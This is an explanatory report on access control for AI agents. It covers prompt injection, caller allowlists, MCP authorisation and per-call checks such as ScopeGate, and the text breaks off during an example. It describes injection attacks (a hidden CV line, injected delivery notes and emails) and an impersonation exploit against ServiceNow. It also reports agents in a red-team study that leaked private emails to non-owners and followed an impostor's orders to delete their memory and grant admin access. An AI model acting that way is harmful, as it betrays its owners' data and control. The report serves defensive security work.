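# Who may call an AI agent and what it may do: how the two kinds of security control work together

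## Agents, callers, permissions and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's output can change things outside the conversation, such as by sending an email, editing a file or moving money. Two kinds of security control protect such a system. Caller control decides which people and programs may call the agent, and action control limits what the agent can do once it is running, whoever called it. Much of the vocabulary for both comes from operating-system research of the 1970s, and most of it applies easily to agents. Problems arise with the text that the agent reads, because a language model cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

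An online shop might use an assistant to sort incoming support requests. The assistant reads each request, looks up the order, files the request under a heading such as "late delivery", and can issue a refund when a parcel has gone missing. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Function calling*, lists refunds for lost orders among the tools a developer might give a model.

The shop can decide separately who may call this assistant and what the assistant may do. The caller is the principal (a term defined below) whose message or event starts the run, so here it is normally the customer. The shop might accept calls from anyone who fills in its contact form, or only from customers who have logged in. It might let the assistant refund any order for any amount, or only the order that the request concerns, up to the price paid. For example, the shop could open the form to everyone and give the assistant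 no refund tool, or it could admit only its own staff and give the assistant full access to the payment account.

### One cycle of the agent

A single request passes through the following steps.

1. A message arrives. The customer submits the form, and the shop's program starts a run.
2. The program puts together a text for the model. It contains the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the customer's message and perhaps some earlier correspondence. The model reads all of this together.
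3. The model proposes a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and a set of arguments, for example the refund tool with an order number and an amount.
4. The surrounding program runs the call.
5. The program sends the result back to the model, along with everything that came before. The model then proposes another call or writes a final answer.

The fourth step matters most for security. "The model never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*; it emits a structured request, and ordinary code carries the request out. The shop's programmers can therefore add a check between the model's request and the refund, and this check does not depend on the model's judgement. However, Anthropic runs the code for some tools, including web search, on its own servers. The model may go through several searches before the shop's application receives any response,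 so the application usually has no opportunity to refuse an individual search.

The arguments passed to a tool deserve as much attention as the choice of tool. OpenAI advises developers not to let the model fill in values that the program already has. For example, if the program has the order number from an earlier menu, the refund function should take no parameters, and the code should supply the number. OpenAI gives this advice to make tool use reliable, but it is also good security practice because nothing in the customer's message can then change which order is refunded.

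Text also accumulates, because each new request to the model contains the earlier messages and tool results. A note that the assistant fetched in its first round is still part of the input when the model chooses its fifth action. The input also includes the tool descriptions, which OpenAI's software inserts into the system message.

### Principals, rights and the access matrix

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and hence as its unit of accountability. A principal can be a person, a program or an organisation. Authentication verifies who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that principal may access. In the paper's airline example, two clerks can prove their identities equally well but are authorised to do different things. A reservation clerk may make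 and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, and a boarding clerk may also print the passenger list for the flights he is responsible for.

The shop's login page likewise authenticates a customer but doesn't decide whether that customer should get a refund for this order. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, insists on separating authentication from authorisation because each fails in its own way. An agent can hold a valid access token and still lack the authority for a particular action. The review counts several principals: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the services that carry out the calls. It treats the model's decision to call a tool as one input to the authorisation decision, which another part of the system has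 to make.

The standard picture of who holds which right comes from Lampson (1971), in *Protection*. He described a matrix with a row for each domain (a context with its own set of powers, for present purposes a principal) and a column for each object that needs protection. Each cell lists the kinds of access that the one has to the other. For the shop, with a courier firm added, a small version might look like this:

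| Principal | Support agent | Order records | Refund service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | call | read own orders | none |
| Shop employee | call | read, write | issue refund |
| Courier firm | none | write delivery notes | none |
| Support agent | none | read | issue refund |

Each column is an access control list, which lists the principals that may use an object. The refund service's list contains the employee and the support agent. Each row is a capability list, which sets out everything that one principal may do. The support agent's row allows it to read order records and issue refunds.

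Lampson counted domains among the objects, and his sample matrix includes "call" as an access attribute. An agent therefore has both a column and a row. Its column is caller control, under which customers and employees may call the agent and the courier firm may not. Its row is action control, which covers what it may do. The column and row share only the cell for the agent calling itself, so a shop can get one of them right and the other badly wrong.

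Even a correct matrix does not rule out misuse of the agent. The customer has no right to issue refunds but may call an agent that has that right. If the customer can get the agent to use it improperly, the agent is what security engineers call a confused deputy. The courier firm has no right to call the agent, but it writes notes that the agent reads. The matrix records only rights over objects, so it does not show that the firm can influence the agent through those notes.

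*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives another reason not to rely too heavily on the matrix. It disputes the common belief that access control lists and capability lists are equivalent ways of storing one table. The paper points out that the matrix is a snapshot, and that a security mechanism also needs rules for how the cells may change. Lampson had proposed such rules, including a "copy flag" on each right that determines whether its holder may pass it on, but most people remember only the table. The paper also identifies practical differences between the two kinds of list. In a system based on access control lists, a program names a file, and the system separately looks up whether the program's user may open it. Such systems usually assign rights to whole user accounts, because an administrator cannot keep a list of every running program up to date. In a capability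 system, each running program can have its own capability list.

An agent that runs under an employee's account has all of that employee's permissions, whether the task is a single refund or a year's bookkeeping. A permission list made for one run could cover only one order and one refund.

The word "capability" has two meanings here. In operating systems, it means an unforgeable token that both names an object and grants a right to it. Saltzer and Schroeder compared it to a ticket, which is enough by itself to prove that the person presenting it may go in. AI researchers mostly use the word for what a model is able to do, such as chemistry or programming. A model that can write a correct refund request still can't issue the refund without a token for the refund service, while a weak model that has the token can do a great deal of damage.

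The rest of this report draws on two of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles. Least privilege means every program and user should work with the smallest set of rights the job requires. Complete mediation means the system should check authority at every access to every object. For agents, least privilege supports tool list restriction, which means deciding in advance which tools the agent gets. Complete mediation supports per-call authorisation, which means checking each proposed call, with its actual arguments, before it runs.

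### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone supplies text that leads a model to act as if the writer had authority they lack. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes this in terms of privilege: each part of the model's input is supposed to carry a certain level of authority, and in an injection the model treats a low-authority passage as if it had a higher level.

In direct injection, the attacker is the caller. For example, a customer might enter text in the contact form that is written to look like an instruction from the shop's management. In indirect injection, someone other than the caller places instructions in material that the agent will read while working. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV, so that an automated screening system takes it as an order to approve the application. Surapani and colleagues list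 emails, web pages, documents, support tickets and stored memories as possible carriers. In the shop, the courier's delivery notes could carry injected instructions.

Caller control helps more against direct injection than against indirect injection. A customer who attempts a direct injection has passed the caller check, so the shop may know the account and can limit or close it. With an indirect injection, the caller may be an honest customer asking about a late parcel. The check correctly admits that customer, and the hostile text comes in later with the order record.

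Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of database language into a form field and a carelessly written program pastes it into a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the value separately. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that the database engine then cannot interpret the value as an instruction, whatever it contains.

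Language models have no equivalent. A model receives the system prompt, the user's request, retrieved documents, tool results and its own earlier reasoning as one continuous stream of tokens (word fragments). Developers put role tags around each passage to show whether it comes from the system, the user or a tool, and so how much authority it should carry, but the tags are part of the same stream.

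Lampson imagined a system in which programs communicate only by messages, and the system puts the sender's number at the front of each message, where the sender cannot alter it. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. A role tag is rather like that first number, since the surrounding program supplies it. But Lampson's recipient is an ordinary program that compares the number with the one it expects and ignores the message if they differ, whereas a language model makes no such comparison. The tag is one of many influences on what the model produces next, and a persuasive passage later in the text may outweigh it.

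*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* provides some experimental support for this. When researchers moved the same instruction from one role to another, the model's output often stayed unchanged. The model may mistake the passage's role, or it may identify the role correctly and disregard the ranking, and its output alone cannot show which. The difference matters to whoever trains the model, but the shop's refund goes out in either case.

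In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be (quoted in Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead*, 2025). Researchers are trying to detect injected instructions, to train models to rank genuine instructions above anything in the data, and to mark for the model which text is data. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that all of these approaches try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one itself. This argument is based on how the models work, not on measurements, and it leaves open the possibility of defences that stop most attacks. But it is a reason not to expect any of these approaches to provide the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query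 gives against SQL injection.

It also makes complete mediation harder to achieve than it looks. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that the principle requires a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request. When the support agent proposes a refund, the shop's program can verify that the model produced the call, but it can't determine from the call alone whether the customer's complaint, the shop's instructions or a line in a delivery note led to it.

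### Trust boundaries

In threat modelling, the practice of working out in advance how someone might attack a system, a trust boundary is any line across which data or requests pass between parties that deserve different degrees of trust. This report uses the term in that wide sense, as do Surapani and colleagues when they observe that a sub-agent with its own memory and credentials can introduce a new trust boundary inside the system. Discussions of agents often use the term only for the check on callers, which causes confusion by implying that everything past that check is safe.

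The shop has at least four trust boundaries. The customer's message crosses one to reach the agent. The order records, which include the courier's notes, cross another when they enter the model's input. The model's proposed call crosses a third when the shop's program picks it up, and the program's request crosses a fourth when it goes to the payment company. Caller control applies at the boundary between the customer and the agent, but not at the one the courier's notes cross with the order records.

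## Controls on who may call an agent

Caller control decides whether a principal may call an agent through a given channel. The channel is the route a request takes, such as a contact form, a chat application or a network address. It matters because the same person may be allowed to call an agent through one channel but not another. The system decides before the model reads any of the message.

The system handles a call in four steps. It first reads the identity the caller claims, such as an account number, an email address or a name on a screen. It then verifies the claim, perhaps by checking a password or by relying on a chat service that has already logged the caller in. Next it compares the verified identity with a rule, for example a list of approved accounts. If the rule allows the caller, the system starts the agent and passes the message to the model.

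If the shop accepts only logged-in customers, someone who fails the login gets an error page. Their complaint never reaches a model, so how persuasive it is makes no difference.

### OpenClaw's rules

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computer or server and reach through chat applications such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Its central program, the gateway, connects those applications to a language model and to tools that can run commands, change files and send messages. Strangers can also write to a chat account, so the gateway has to filter messages by sender.

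OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* sets out four policies for direct messages, of which pairing is the default. Under pairing, an unknown sender receives a short code, and the gateway ignores the sender until the owner approves that code on the command line. The gateway then adds the sender to a stored allowlist. Codes expire after an hour, and each channel holds at most three pending requests, so a stranger can't flood the owner with requests. If a friend reads her code out over the phone, the owner also knows which chat account is hers.

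The other three policies are simpler. "Allowlist" blocks unknown senders without offering them a code, "open" admits everyone, and "disabled" admits nobody. To choose "open", the owner must also put a wildcard in the allowlist, which makes it harder to admit everyone by accident.

Groups have separate rules. According to OpenClaw's description of pairing, the owner's approval of a sender for direct messages does not let that sender command the agent in a group. When a group message arrives, the gateway first checks its rules for that group and its senders. It then applies the mention gate, if there is one, and ignores messages that don't mention the agent. A reply to the agent counts as a mention but does not get an unlisted sender past the allowlist. A mention gate alone controls callers only weakly, since anyone in the room can type the agent's name. It mostly keeps the agent out of conversations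 that don't concern it.

OpenClaw's developers used to describe open groups as a last resort in their documentation. They now accept them for private rooms whose members the owner trusts, but still recommend sender lists and mention gates for rooms that strangers can join. In an open private room, the membership list serves as the allowlist, so anyone who can add members can also add callers.

The gateway relies on what the chat service reports about a sender to verify who they are. An account number is much better evidence than a display name, which users can often change. OpenClaw therefore lists the settings that match senders by name as dangerous.

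OpenClaw's *Security trust model* puts the defences in the order "identity first, scope next, model last". The owner first decides who can talk to the agent, and then where it can act, using tool restrictions, device permissions and sandboxing (running code in an isolated environment). The last step is to assume that someone will manipulate the model anyway, and to design the system to limit the damage. Identity comes first because, according to the developers, most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." They place group allowlists under scope, but this report defines them as caller control because they determine whose message starts the agent.

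In an ordinary installation, much of the security depends on controlling who may call the agent, because OpenClaw by default runs commands on the owner's machine without asking for approval, on the assumption that a trusted operator is in charge. The developers support only one trust boundary per gateway, so each gateway should serve either a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. People who may be hostile to each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines or under separate operating-system accounts.

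A sensible rule can still fail because of a bug in the code that enforces it. OSV's *CVE-2026-22170* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes such a bug in OpenClaw's optional BlueBubbles plugin. If the owner left the allowlist empty, the pairing and allowlist policies stopped working and outsiders could send the agent direct messages, even though most people would expect an empty list to admit nobody. OpenClaw's developers fixed this flaw in version 2026.2.22. However, according to the current documentation, an empty channel allowlist still leaves slash commands, which are typed instructions to the gateway, effectively open.

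According to OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026), another flaw let a program with limited write permission change the rules on who could use a channel. In versions before 2026.3.24, the command for editing the allowlist did not recheck the program's permissions. Whoever can edit the list of callers can add themselves to it, so the flaw illustrates Miller, Yee and Shapiro's point that an access matrix also needs rules for changing its cells.

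### Programs and other agents as callers

Programs also call agents, and they usually have no chat account to check. A program that connects to OpenClaw's gateway can present a shared token or password, or come through a proxy that has already identified the user. If the owner has set up none of these methods, the gateway refuses the connection. A shared secret is easy to manage, but by itself it shows only that the caller knows it, not which of the programs sharing it is calling.

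The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, has a more elaborate scheme. An MCP client, which is usually part of an agent, sends requests to an MCP server, which might offer access to a calendar or a database. The server may also give access to another agent, in which case its check on clients controls who may call that agent.

The scheme in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) is based on OAuth, the standard many websites use to ask a user to let one service access their account at another. An authorisation server issues access tokens, and the MCP server accepts or rejects them.

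1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and tells the client where to find the details of its authorisation server.
2. The client opens the authorisation server's page in the user's browser. Its request includes a "resource" parameter with the address of the MCP server it wants to use.
3. The user approves the access, and the authorisation server returns a code through the browser.
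4. The client exchanges the code for an access token, again giving the MCP server's address. It also presents a secret that it created at the start, so that someone who has intercepted the code can't use it.
5. The client attaches the token to every request. Each time, the MCP server must check that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this particular server.

The resource parameter binds a token to one recipient. Suppose the shop's agent uses the courier firm's MCP server and the payment company's MCP server. The courier's server receives a token whenever the agent asks about a parcel. If that token also worked at the payment company, a malicious or compromised courier server could use it there to pose as the shop's agent. The payment company's server must reject the token because it was issued for a different recipient. Model Context Protocol (2025) already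 required clients to send this parameter.

For the same reason, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server to pass a client's token along to another service. If the server needs to call that service, it must obtain a separate token. (How much of the original caller's authority should go with such a call is a question about delegation, which a later section covers.)

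Binding restricts where a token works but does not prevent theft. Because these are bearer tokens, anyone who steals one can use it at the server it was meant for, and the requests will look legitimate. The protocol therefore requires secure storage and recommends that tokens expire quickly. Binding also depends on the authorisation server supporting the resource parameter, which clients must send even if the server does not support it.

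The scheme is optional, so an MCP server can comply with the standard and still accept requests from anyone who can reach it. The scheme applies only to connections over HTTP, the protocol that web traffic uses. A client and server that communicate through a local program's standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment instead.

### The ServiceNow flaw

When a program passes on a message from a person, the system must verify the identities of both the program and the person. ServiceNow, whose software companies use for IT support and other internal services, handled both checks badly in a feature for connecting AI agents. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (January 2026) reports that an outsider could, without logging in, impersonate a user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

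ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, can receive messages from outside programs such as a company's Slack integration. The outside program proves its identity with a secret, and ServiceNow then links the person who is writing to a ServiceNow account. For the new AI agent connections, ServiceNow had shipped the same fixed secret to every customer, and the linking step required only an email address. Anyone with the secret could therefore supply an employee's email address and send messages that the system would treat as the employee's. Single sign-on and multi-factor authentication (asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) did not prevent this, because this route did not use them. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found the problem and reported it in October 2025.

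The system thus established an identity and applied that user's permissions to it, but it never properly verified that the caller was the user.

Costello judged that these two mistakes would have posed a fairly small risk by themselves. An attacker could have sent misleading messages to human support staff under someone else's name, without seeing the replies. The AI agents made the mistakes far more serious. One example agent that ServiceNow supplied to customers could create records in any table of the database. In his demonstration, Costello impersonated an administrator and had this agent create a new account with full administrative rights. The agent's tool required confirmation before each change, but this gave no protection because Costello could confirm the change while still impersonating the administrator.

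Costello also found that someone could use this route to run an agent the company had never connected to a chat channel, as long as the agent was active and the impersonated user had the necessary permissions. An administrator who checked the list of connected channels would have missed this route, so a caller check has to cover every channel that can start an agent.

AppOmni believes multi-factor authentication at the linking step would have stopped the impersonation. A less powerful agent would have limited the damage. ServiceNow addressed both problems by replacing the shared credentials and removing the example agent. In the public vulnerability record, it classified the flaw as "execution with unnecessary privileges", a category that covers what a program may do, not who may call it.

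AppOmni calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, though it sells security products for ServiceNow. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

### Leaving the decision to the model

A developer could instead let every message through and leave the model to work out who its owner is. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that worked largely this way. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with a group of OpenClaw agents and tried to make them fail. Four of the agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, access to email and the chat service Discord, unrestricted use of the command line, and no limits on its tools.

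Every agent had an owner with administrative control over it. Non-owners could also write to the agent on Discord or by email. OpenClaw added the agent's configuration files, which included information about the user, to the model's input on every turn. Whether an agent followed a non-owner's instructions therefore depended mostly on how the model interpreted the conversation.

The agents carried out most of the non-owners' requests. They ran commands, listed and transferred files, and disclosed private emails, even when the request had no clear purpose and didn't benefit the owner. One researcher said he urgently needed to sort out a problem with some emails. The agent he asked, named Ash, gave him a file listing 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails.

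The agents did refuse some requests, particularly those that looked suspicious. Some refusals held. For example, the agents would not hand over their configuration files or help send emails under a false sender's name. Others were easy to get around. In one test, the team planted personal details in a fictional owner's mailbox. The agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number contained in an email, but when a non-owner asked for the email itself, the agent supplied all of it, including the number and the owner's bank details. Another agent revealed its owner's private email address while refusing to arrange a meeting with the owner.

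The most direct test of identity used Discord display names. A non-owner changed his display name to match that of Ash's owner, Chris. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that his user ID had not changed and refused his requests. He then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier exchange and accepted him as the owner. It followed his instructions to delete its memory and configuration files, and it gave him administrative access.

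Ash had the information it needed to catch the impostor in the first channel, but nothing made it apply the same test in the second. A few lines of ordinary code can compare the sender's user ID with the owner's on every message, and the result does not depend on the sender's tone or on what the model remembers. Shapira and colleagues suggest, as a partial remedy, putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions. This would give the model better evidence but still leave the comparison to the model. If code in the gateway had made the comparison instead, the impostor would probably have received only a pairing code in the new channel.

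A model also cannot block people from messaging it. In another test, a researcher pressed Ash over a real breach of privacy until it agreed to leave the server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it answered again whenever someone new wrote to it. Shapira and colleagues observe that even an agent with perfect judgement would have failed here, because it could not filter its incoming messages.

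These experiments show that the failures can happen, but the researchers were looking for vulnerabilities and said they were not estimating how often failures occur. They also did not run a matching set of agents behind a strict sender check, so the comparison with OpenClaw's allowlists is an inference from how the software works. A sender check would not have prevented all of the trouble, because some of it arrived by email, and an assistant that manages an inbox has to read mail from people who have no right to give it orders.

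The model's judgement is still useful after the caller check, because it can sometimes detect a strange request from an approved colleague, which a sender list cannot do.

### What caller control achieves, and its main limit

The first benefit of caller control is that fewer people can attack the agent directly. An OpenClaw agent with an open message policy will act on messages from anyone who finds its account. With pairing, a stranger has to take over an approved account, find a flaw in the gateway or persuade the owner to approve a code.

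Caller control also makes people accountable, because the shop can trace a fraudulent refund to the account that started the run. The trace is only as reliable as the system's verification of callers. In the ServiceNow case, the system processed the attacker's requests under the victim's identity, so anyone relying on that identity would have blamed the victim.

A plain admission check decides whether a person may start the agent. Its main limit is that the agent then has the same tools and permissions no matter who called it. In OpenClaw's words, "Everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares that agent's delegated tool authority."

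For example, a company might let everyone in its Slack workspace message one shared agent. If the agent can run commands and read confidential files, anyone in the workspace may be able to get it to do so, including people who could not open the files themselves. Anthropic's GitHub action checks whether a caller has write access to the code repository, but that check also controls only who may call the agent.

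Giving each person a separate conversation does not solve this problem. By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one session, so its developers recommend separate sessions when several people use the same agent. This stops one user's messages from appearing in another's conversation, but the agent has the same permissions in every session. The session key tells the gateway which conversation to use and does not grant or restrict any rights.

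One remedy is to split the agent rather than the conversation. The shop could give customers an agent that can look up orders but has no refund tool, and reserve a second agent with the refund tool for staff. Each caller check would then guard a smaller set of rights, but the shop would have to run and maintain two agents. This works only if the shop also enforces the difference in what the two agents can do.

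## Controls on what an agent may do

Developers can use action control to limit what an agent does in four ways. They can restrict the list of tools they offer the model, as when a shop withholds the refund tool from its customers' assistant. They can also restrict the rights of the credential behind each tool, and the files and network addresses that the agent's code can reach. Finally, they can check each proposed call before it runs. These controls range from the tool list, which is the coarsest, to the check on each call, which is the finest.

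### Tool lists, credentials and sandboxes

To restrict the tool list, the shop's program leaves the refund tool out of the descriptions it sends to the model and refuses to run any tool that isn't on the list. Injected text then can't trigger a refund through that tool. This is safer than offering every tool and relying on the model to choose one no more powerful than the task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

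A tool list can only allow or forbid a whole tool, so it can't permit a refund on one order and forbid it on another. How much it restricts the agent also depends on how broad each tool is. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) tests its design on Pi, a toolkit for coding agents, with four built-in tools enabled. Three read, write and edit files, and the fourth runs commands. Removing the first three would hardly limit the agent, since it could still read, write and edit files by running commands. The ServiceNow agent described earlier had a similar problem, because its tool could create records in any table.

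Most tools present a credential, such as an access token, to an outside service. The service enforces the limits on what that credential allows, so they still hold if a bug in the agent's program lets a bad call through. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, points out that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons. Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and role-based limits may read or change sensitive data beyond its intended permissions. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends temporary credentials that expire automatically, with stricter conditions for sensitive data.

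The credential often allows more than the tool list does. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined connectors, the ready-made links between AI assistants and services such as Gmail, and compared the permissions each one requested with the smallest set its advertised tools needed. Six of the ChatGPT and Claude connectors it examined requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only tools for reading emails, but its credential also allowed changing and deleting them. The credential covered 50 of Gmail's API methods (the operations a service offers to other programs), when 32 would have been enough. Only the tool list kept the agent from using the extra methods.

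Even a well-chosen credential is usually too coarse for the shop's rule about refunds. OAuth divides permissions into scopes. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope covers a type of operation, such as starting a transfer, not a transfer of a particular sum to a particular person. The service can't distinguish the transfer the user wanted from any other the token permits. Cloud providers can be more precise. Zhu and colleagues note that these providers' permission systems can control each action on each resource.

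A sandbox limits which files and processes the agent's code can touch, and a network allowlist limits which addresses it can contact. Both matter most for agents that run commands. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, notes that Claude Code and OpenClaw both offer sandboxing but leave the user to turn it on. He also warns that a sandbox doesn't protect against misuse of the tools and credentials the agent needs for its job. For example, the shop's allowlist has to include the payment company's address, so it can't block a fraudulent refund, which goes to the same address as a correct one. A strict allowlist also prevents an agent from browsing for information, and somebody has to extend it for every new service.

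McKerchar, who works at the security company Sophos, recommends keeping credentials away from the agent as well. A separate process holds the credential, makes the request in a fixed format and returns only the result. The agent then can't leak the credential or redirect the request, but it also can't try an operation for which nobody has defined a tool. It can still misuse the tools it has. If the refund tool accepts any order number, the agent can refund the wrong order without ever seeing the shop's payment key.

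### Checking each call

In per-call authorisation, ordinary code receives the name of the proposed tool, its arguments and some facts about the session, and allows or refuses the call. This code can enforce the shop's actual rule: refund only the order the request concerns, up to the price paid. It can also respond to what has happened during the run, for instance by withdrawing permissions once the agent has read untrusted text or by leaving all writes to a separate step. Later sections cover both.

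*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) compares a check of this kind with a restricted tool list on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which some of what the agent reads contains injected instructions. To make the list, a model chose the tools that a task needed before the agent started, and the program removed the rest. With the list, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks than with Progent's per-call rules. The paper attributes both results to the coarseness of the list. If a task involves sending one email, the list has to allow emails to anyone or block the one that the user wants.

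Per-call authorisation can't stop an attack whose tool calls all follow the rules. Suppose a false delivery note reports a parcel as lost, and the shop's assistant refunds the right order for the right amount. The call satisfies every condition, although the refund is a mistake. Shi and colleagues also exclude two kinds of attack in which no tool call breaks the rules: those that lead an agent to prefer one legitimate product over another, and those that change only what the agent writes to the user.

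### What three agent frameworks check by default

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library of code that passes text to the model and runs the calls that the model proposes. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public source code of three products in June 2026. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are general frameworks, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He examined a fixed version of each and looked for a mandatory check on a call's actual argument values, after the model proposes the call and before it takes effect. The check had to give the same answer every time for the same input and refuse the call if anything went wrong.

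He found that, by default, all three restrict the tool list and none checks argument values in this way. He calls restricting the list "capability gating", though it doesn't involve capabilities in the operating-system sense.

LangChain looks up the tool the model named, usually checks the form of the input, and runs the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe each step, but these are not guaranteed to be able to stop a call. LlamaIndex also looks up the tool by name and passes on the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but does not record a security event. Stripe's toolkit lets developers choose the permitted actions, and Stripe's restricted keys also limit what the credential can do. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on the model's values for the amount, currency, customer and several other fields.

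A format check cannot replace authorisation. It can reject an account number with a missing letter, but it will accept an attacker's account number because that has the same format as the merchant's.

The audit is easy to verify because the code is public and the versions are fixed, but it covers only what happens when a developer exposes a tool with real effects and adds no check. Developers can add one, and Shi and colleagues built one for LangChain as a small piece of middleware, code that sits between the framework and its tools. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap in LangChain and LlamaIndex by running code. For Stripe, he only read the toolkit and did not examine the company's remote server, which may make further checks. He does not call any of his findings a vulnerability in these products.

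### ScopeGate, applied to one call

Mellafe Zuvic also wrote a control called ScopeGate, which sits between the model and the tools. In his main example, an agent working for a merchant has a tool that changes the payout account, the bank account that receives the merchant's takings. Injected text has led the model to propose switching to an attacker's account. ScopeGate goes through five stages.

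1. *Scope.* ScopeGate looks for the tool in the operator's policy and refuses the call if it isn't there. The payout tool is in the policy, so the call continues.
2. *Permitted values.* The operator can attach a list of permitted values to any argument. The list for the payout account contains one verified account, which belongs to the merchant. The call names a different one, so ScopeGate refuses it and the tool never runs.
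3. *Money ceiling.* If the call had named the verified account, ScopeGate would next have looked for an amount. Changing an account involves none, so this stage does not apply. A refund would need a finite amount between zero and the operator's ceiling.
4. *Idempotency key.* This is an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. If the policy requires a key for the tool, the surrounding program must have supplied one. ScopeGate refuses the call if the key is missing.
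5. *Default denial.* ScopeGate allows a call only if it has passed all the earlier stages. It treats any error in its own code as a refusal.

If the list contains only one account, the tool can set the payout account only to that one. A merchant who changes banks must therefore wait for the operator to add the new account. The second stage also covers only the arguments that the operator has restricted. If the operator forgot to attach a list to the payout account, the attacker's account would pass.

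An early version of the third stage had a bug that let through the special value "not a number". The stage rejected an amount only if it was greater than the ceiling, and in standard computer arithmetic that comparison is false for "not a number". ScopeGate now accepts an amount only after confirming that it is finite and within range.

The operator's list works because nothing in the model's input can change it. If the model could add accounts to the list, an injection that changed the proposed account could also add that account to the list. Mellafe Zuvic therefore forbids taking any part of the policy from model output, directly or indirectly. This includes policies a model drafts before deployment, values it supplies at the start of a session and updates it makes later. The permitted values must come from data the operator controls and stay fixed for the whole conversation.

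The same reasoning applies if the model is compromised. An attacker might have tampered with its training so that a certain phrase triggers a harmful call. ScopeGate would compare that call with the same list, regardless of why the model proposed it.

### How good the evidence for ScopeGate is

Mellafe Zuvic tested how often 27 models attempted unauthorised calls in a sandbox with no control to block them. He used injected text that presented the harmful action as part of the user's task. The mean rate of attempts was 0.603 for the 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. This suggests that companies using cheap models for high-volume work have a greater need for a control outside the model.

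The rates behind the two averages varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini attempted the unauthorised call every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did, but both groups contained models with high rates. The paper gives no confidence interval for the difference between the averages. The wording of the attack also matters a great deal. In a separate set of runs, Mistral Large attempted 2.7% of the unauthorised calls when the injected text was crude and 45.9% when it was presented as part of the task.

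The tests of ScopeGate itself produced no failures. It refused all 48 calls in a fixed set of bypass attempts, which included altered account names, misspelt tool names and strange amounts. In an adaptive test, another model received the reason for each refusal and tried again, for 40 rounds. ScopeGate refused all 29 of that model's unauthorised proposals and allowed its 2 legitimate calls. The other 9 proposals were malformed. In a separate test, ScopeGate also allowed all 10 legitimate calls that two cheaper models made.

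These figures come from one author testing his own control with mocked payments. Some refusals were certain in advance because the list contained only the merchant's account, not the attacker's. The altered names and odd amounts are more informative because they test whether the code compares values correctly, and this fixed set exposed the "not a number" bug.

The ten legitimate calls are weak evidence of how often the controls would inconvenience legitimate customers. Even if they were a random sample of a shop's ordinary traffic, ten calls without a refusal would be compatible with a true refusal rate of about one in four. A realistic test would need hundreds of calls, including ones that involve new accounts and partial refunds. Surapani and colleagues complain that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such controls, and they want evaluations to measure false refusals and the burden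 on users as well as the attacks prevented.

### Three ways to write the policy

In ScopeGate, the operator writes the policy. Progent has a model write the rules, MiniScope derives permissions from a service's existing documentation, and AgentCap uses hand-written rules that also check where an argument came from.

A **Progent** policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. Ordinary code checks every call and refuses any that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request alone and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

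In an example by Shi and colleagues, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

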